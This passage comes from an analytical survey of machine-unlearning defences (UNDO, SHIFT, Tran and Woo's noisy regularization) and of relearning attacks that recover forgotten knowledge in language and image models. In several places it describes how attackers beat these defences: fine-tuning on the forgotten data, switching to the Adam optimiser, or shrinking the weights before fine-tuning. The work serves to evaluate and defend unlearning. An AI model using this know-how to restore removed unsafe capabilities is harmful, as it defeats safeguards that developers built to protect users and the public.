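UNDO, the method that Lee and colleagues built on this finding, damages a copy of the unlearned model's weights and then distils the undamaged model into the damaged one. In the example, removing a quarter of every weight (α = 0.25) cuts the memory from 4 to 3, and one step of relearning then produces an output of 1.8 instead of 3.2. With α = 0.75, the memory falls to 1 and one step produces 0.2, the same as for the retrained model. Before relearning, the output on the forgotten question stays at 0, so distillation does not rebuild the memory.

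The same damage affects the weights that the retained data need, which distillation does have to rebuild. A larger α therefore gives more resistance but requires more computation. Lee and colleagues stopped the repair once the model had regained 95% of the unlearned model's performance on the retained data, or after one pass through the pretraining data. At α = 0.6, the repair used about 35% of the pretraining data in the Korean experiment and 20% in the arithmetic one.

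Their attack was much stronger than the ones on SHIFT or on Siddiqui and colleagues' classifiers. It trained the model on the forgotten material itself for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens for Korean. They ran it at ten learning rates and kept the attacker's best result at each point. They also tested two older defences against relearning: SAM, which looks for weights where small changes barely affect the loss, and RepNoise, which adds noise to the model's internal representations. Both deteriorated badly under the longer attacks, while UNDO held up better.

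The result also depends on the model that UNDO copies, because distillation cannot repair a poor compromise between forgetting and utility. Lee and colleagues first tried distilling unlearned models into entirely random weights. In the arithmetic experiment, a model unlearned with MaxEnt, which makes predictions on forgotten material as uncertain as possible, kept 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction but only 1.3% on multiplication and division. The model unlearned with RMU kept 62% and 6.8%, and its distilled copy resisted relearning less well.

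Lost general performance is much harder to restore in a larger model. The table shows Gemma-2-2B's scores on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge, after damage without noise and repair on 300 million tokens.

| Share of each weight removed (α) | MMLU accuracy after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

The setting that worked well in the small models left Gemma-2-2B performing no better than chance. Google trained Gemma-2-2B on 2 trillion tokens, so a repair using 35% of the pretraining data, as in the Korean experiment, would need 700 billion. That is more than 2,000 times what Lee and colleagues used. They expect that a developer with the original data and more computing power could repair the model properly. The small-model results make this plausible, but nobody has shown it at this scale.

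Attackers can also shrink the weights. Some of the attacks on Gemma shrank every weight by 5% before fine-tuning, and RepNoise was much more vulnerable to these attacks than to the others. An evaluator can add this step to a relearning test with one line of code.

### Scoring a model by how slowly it relearns

Tran and Woo focus on the relearning attack rather than on where the retrained model's weights lie. They measure relearning convergence delay in image classifiers by fine-tuning on the forgotten images for 100 epochs and summing the error rate after each epoch. In one comparison, the retrained model scored 44.9, random relabelling 30.8, SCRUB 8.4 and simple fine-tuning on retained images 4.3. During relearning, the retrained model therefore got an average of about 45% of the forgotten images wrong, compared with about 4% for the fine-tuned model.

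For an attacker who uses gradient descent, Tran and Woo prove an upper limit on the delay:

delay ≤ (λ₁/λ_d) × (L − L*).

L is the unlearned model's loss on the forget set, and L* is the lowest loss that relearning can reach. λ₁ and λ_d are the loss's largest and smallest curvatures at the unlearned weights, and λ₁/λ_d is the condition number. The reasoning is that each step of size 1/λ₁ removes at least a fraction λ_d/λ₁ of the remaining excess loss. If the condition number is 100, each step removes at least 1%, so the sum of the excess losses over all steps is at most 100 times the starting excess.

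This suggests two ways to slow relearning. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set, and repeatedly mixing the weights with random starting weights is meant to raise the condition number. Tran and Woo argue that training normally lowers the condition number, so partly undoing the training should raise it again.

But raising an upper limit on the delay does not always raise the delay. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 100 along one weight and 1 along another. Moving the first weight by 0.1 or the second by 1 gives the same excess loss, 0.5, and the same limit, 50. Gradient descent reverses the first move in one step, for a delay of 0.5. It reverses the second by only 1% of the remaining distance per step, for a delay of about 25. The delay here too depends on the direction of the move, which the limit does not take into account.

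The theory also assumes that the loss is convex, with no separate valleys, and that relearning always ends at the same best solution. Neural networks don't satisfy these assumptions, and the distance defence itself depends on the loss having several valleys. Networks also have directions in which the loss is flat, such as the batch-norm rescalings described earlier, so the smallest curvature is at most zero and the upper limit becomes infinite.

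### The noise-based method in practice

Even so, the method works well on image classifiers. Tran and Woo trained a ResNet-50 on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, and then unlearned a random 30% of the training images. The version that used mixing without gradient ascent scored 54.0% on test images, compared with 54.6% for the retrained model. On the forgotten images it scored 50.8%, compared with 47.0% for the retrained model and 60.9% for simple fine-tuning. This version also had a consistently high relearning delay. Random images are a fair test here because the retrained model gets more than half of them wrong, so an attacker has plenty to recover. Adding gradient ascent did not improve the match with the retrained model.

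The mixing acts mainly as weight decay, although Tran and Woo call it "Noisy Regularization". Each step replaces 0.01% of every weight on CIFAR-10 and 0.001% on TinyImageNet. Over 100 epochs, this would shrink the original weights to about 6% of their size on CIFAR-10 and 58% on TinyImageNet, not counting what training on retained images rebuilds. The method is therefore close to UNDO without noise, except that it shrinks the weights gradually and repairs them with ordinary training instead of distillation.

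The main weakness appeared when Tran and Woo changed the attacker's optimiser. They made Stable Diffusion, an image generator, unlearn nudity, then retrained it on the unwanted content with Adam. Adding the mixing to an unlearning method called ESD cut the share of nude images before the attack from 41% to 22%, but the model then relearned the content slightly faster, with the relearning delay falling from 538 to 524. Adding gradient ascent as well lowered the delay to 517.

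A likely reason is that Adam rescales each weight's gradient. In the example with curvatures of 100 and 1, this would let both weights return at a similar speed and remove most of the protection a high condition number offers. Tran and Woo acknowledge that their framework is less effective against Adam. Attackers can choose their own optimiser, so a defence that works only against plain gradient descent offers little security.

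### What each method needs

| Method | Starting weights | Data | Reported computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight Dist Reg | original | retain set | 100 epochs, nearly as long as retraining |
| SHIFT | original and base | forget set and retain set | 19 minutes, compared with 15 for NPO |
| UNDO | original | small labelled samples of both kinds, and a large unlabelled corpus | 60–80% of retraining at the strongest setting |
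| Tran and Woo's method | original | retain set, and the forget set for gradient ascent | 100 epochs, compared with 400 for retraining |

A plain distance penalty uses the least information, so it cannot distinguish (3, 0) from (3, 8). SHIFT can distinguish them because it also uses the base weights. To remove something a model learned in pretraining, it therefore needs a checkpoint from before the model learned it, which the owner may not have. For an image classifier trained from scratch, the base would be the random starting weights, and the linear approximation would have to hold over all of training.

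An owner who has both the base weights and the retain set could more simply repeat the fine-tuning without the forgotten data, which removes that data's influence exactly. SHIFT is useful only when that run would take much longer than SHIFT itself, so SHIFT's 19 minutes should be compared with the time for that run as well as with NPO's 15 minutes.

UNDO doesn't need an earlier checkpoint, and the model's owner has to label less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. It can therefore target knowledge learned in pretraining, whereas retraining would require someone to find and remove every relevant document. However, repairing the model may take almost as much compute as pretraining.

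When the base weights are available, a simple penalty may be able to push the weights in the right direction if it penalises distance from the base instead of rewarding distance from the original. In the two-weight example, training on retained data with a squared-error loss on the first weight and a penalty of 0.0005 times the squared distance from (0, 0) ends at (2.997, 0), almost exactly the retrained model. Ordinary weight decay is the same kind of penalty, but measured from zero instead of the base. On a real language model, penalising distance from the base would probably need much longer training on the retain set than SHIFT's 16 healing steps, given how much utility the researchers lost when they kept the trial model.
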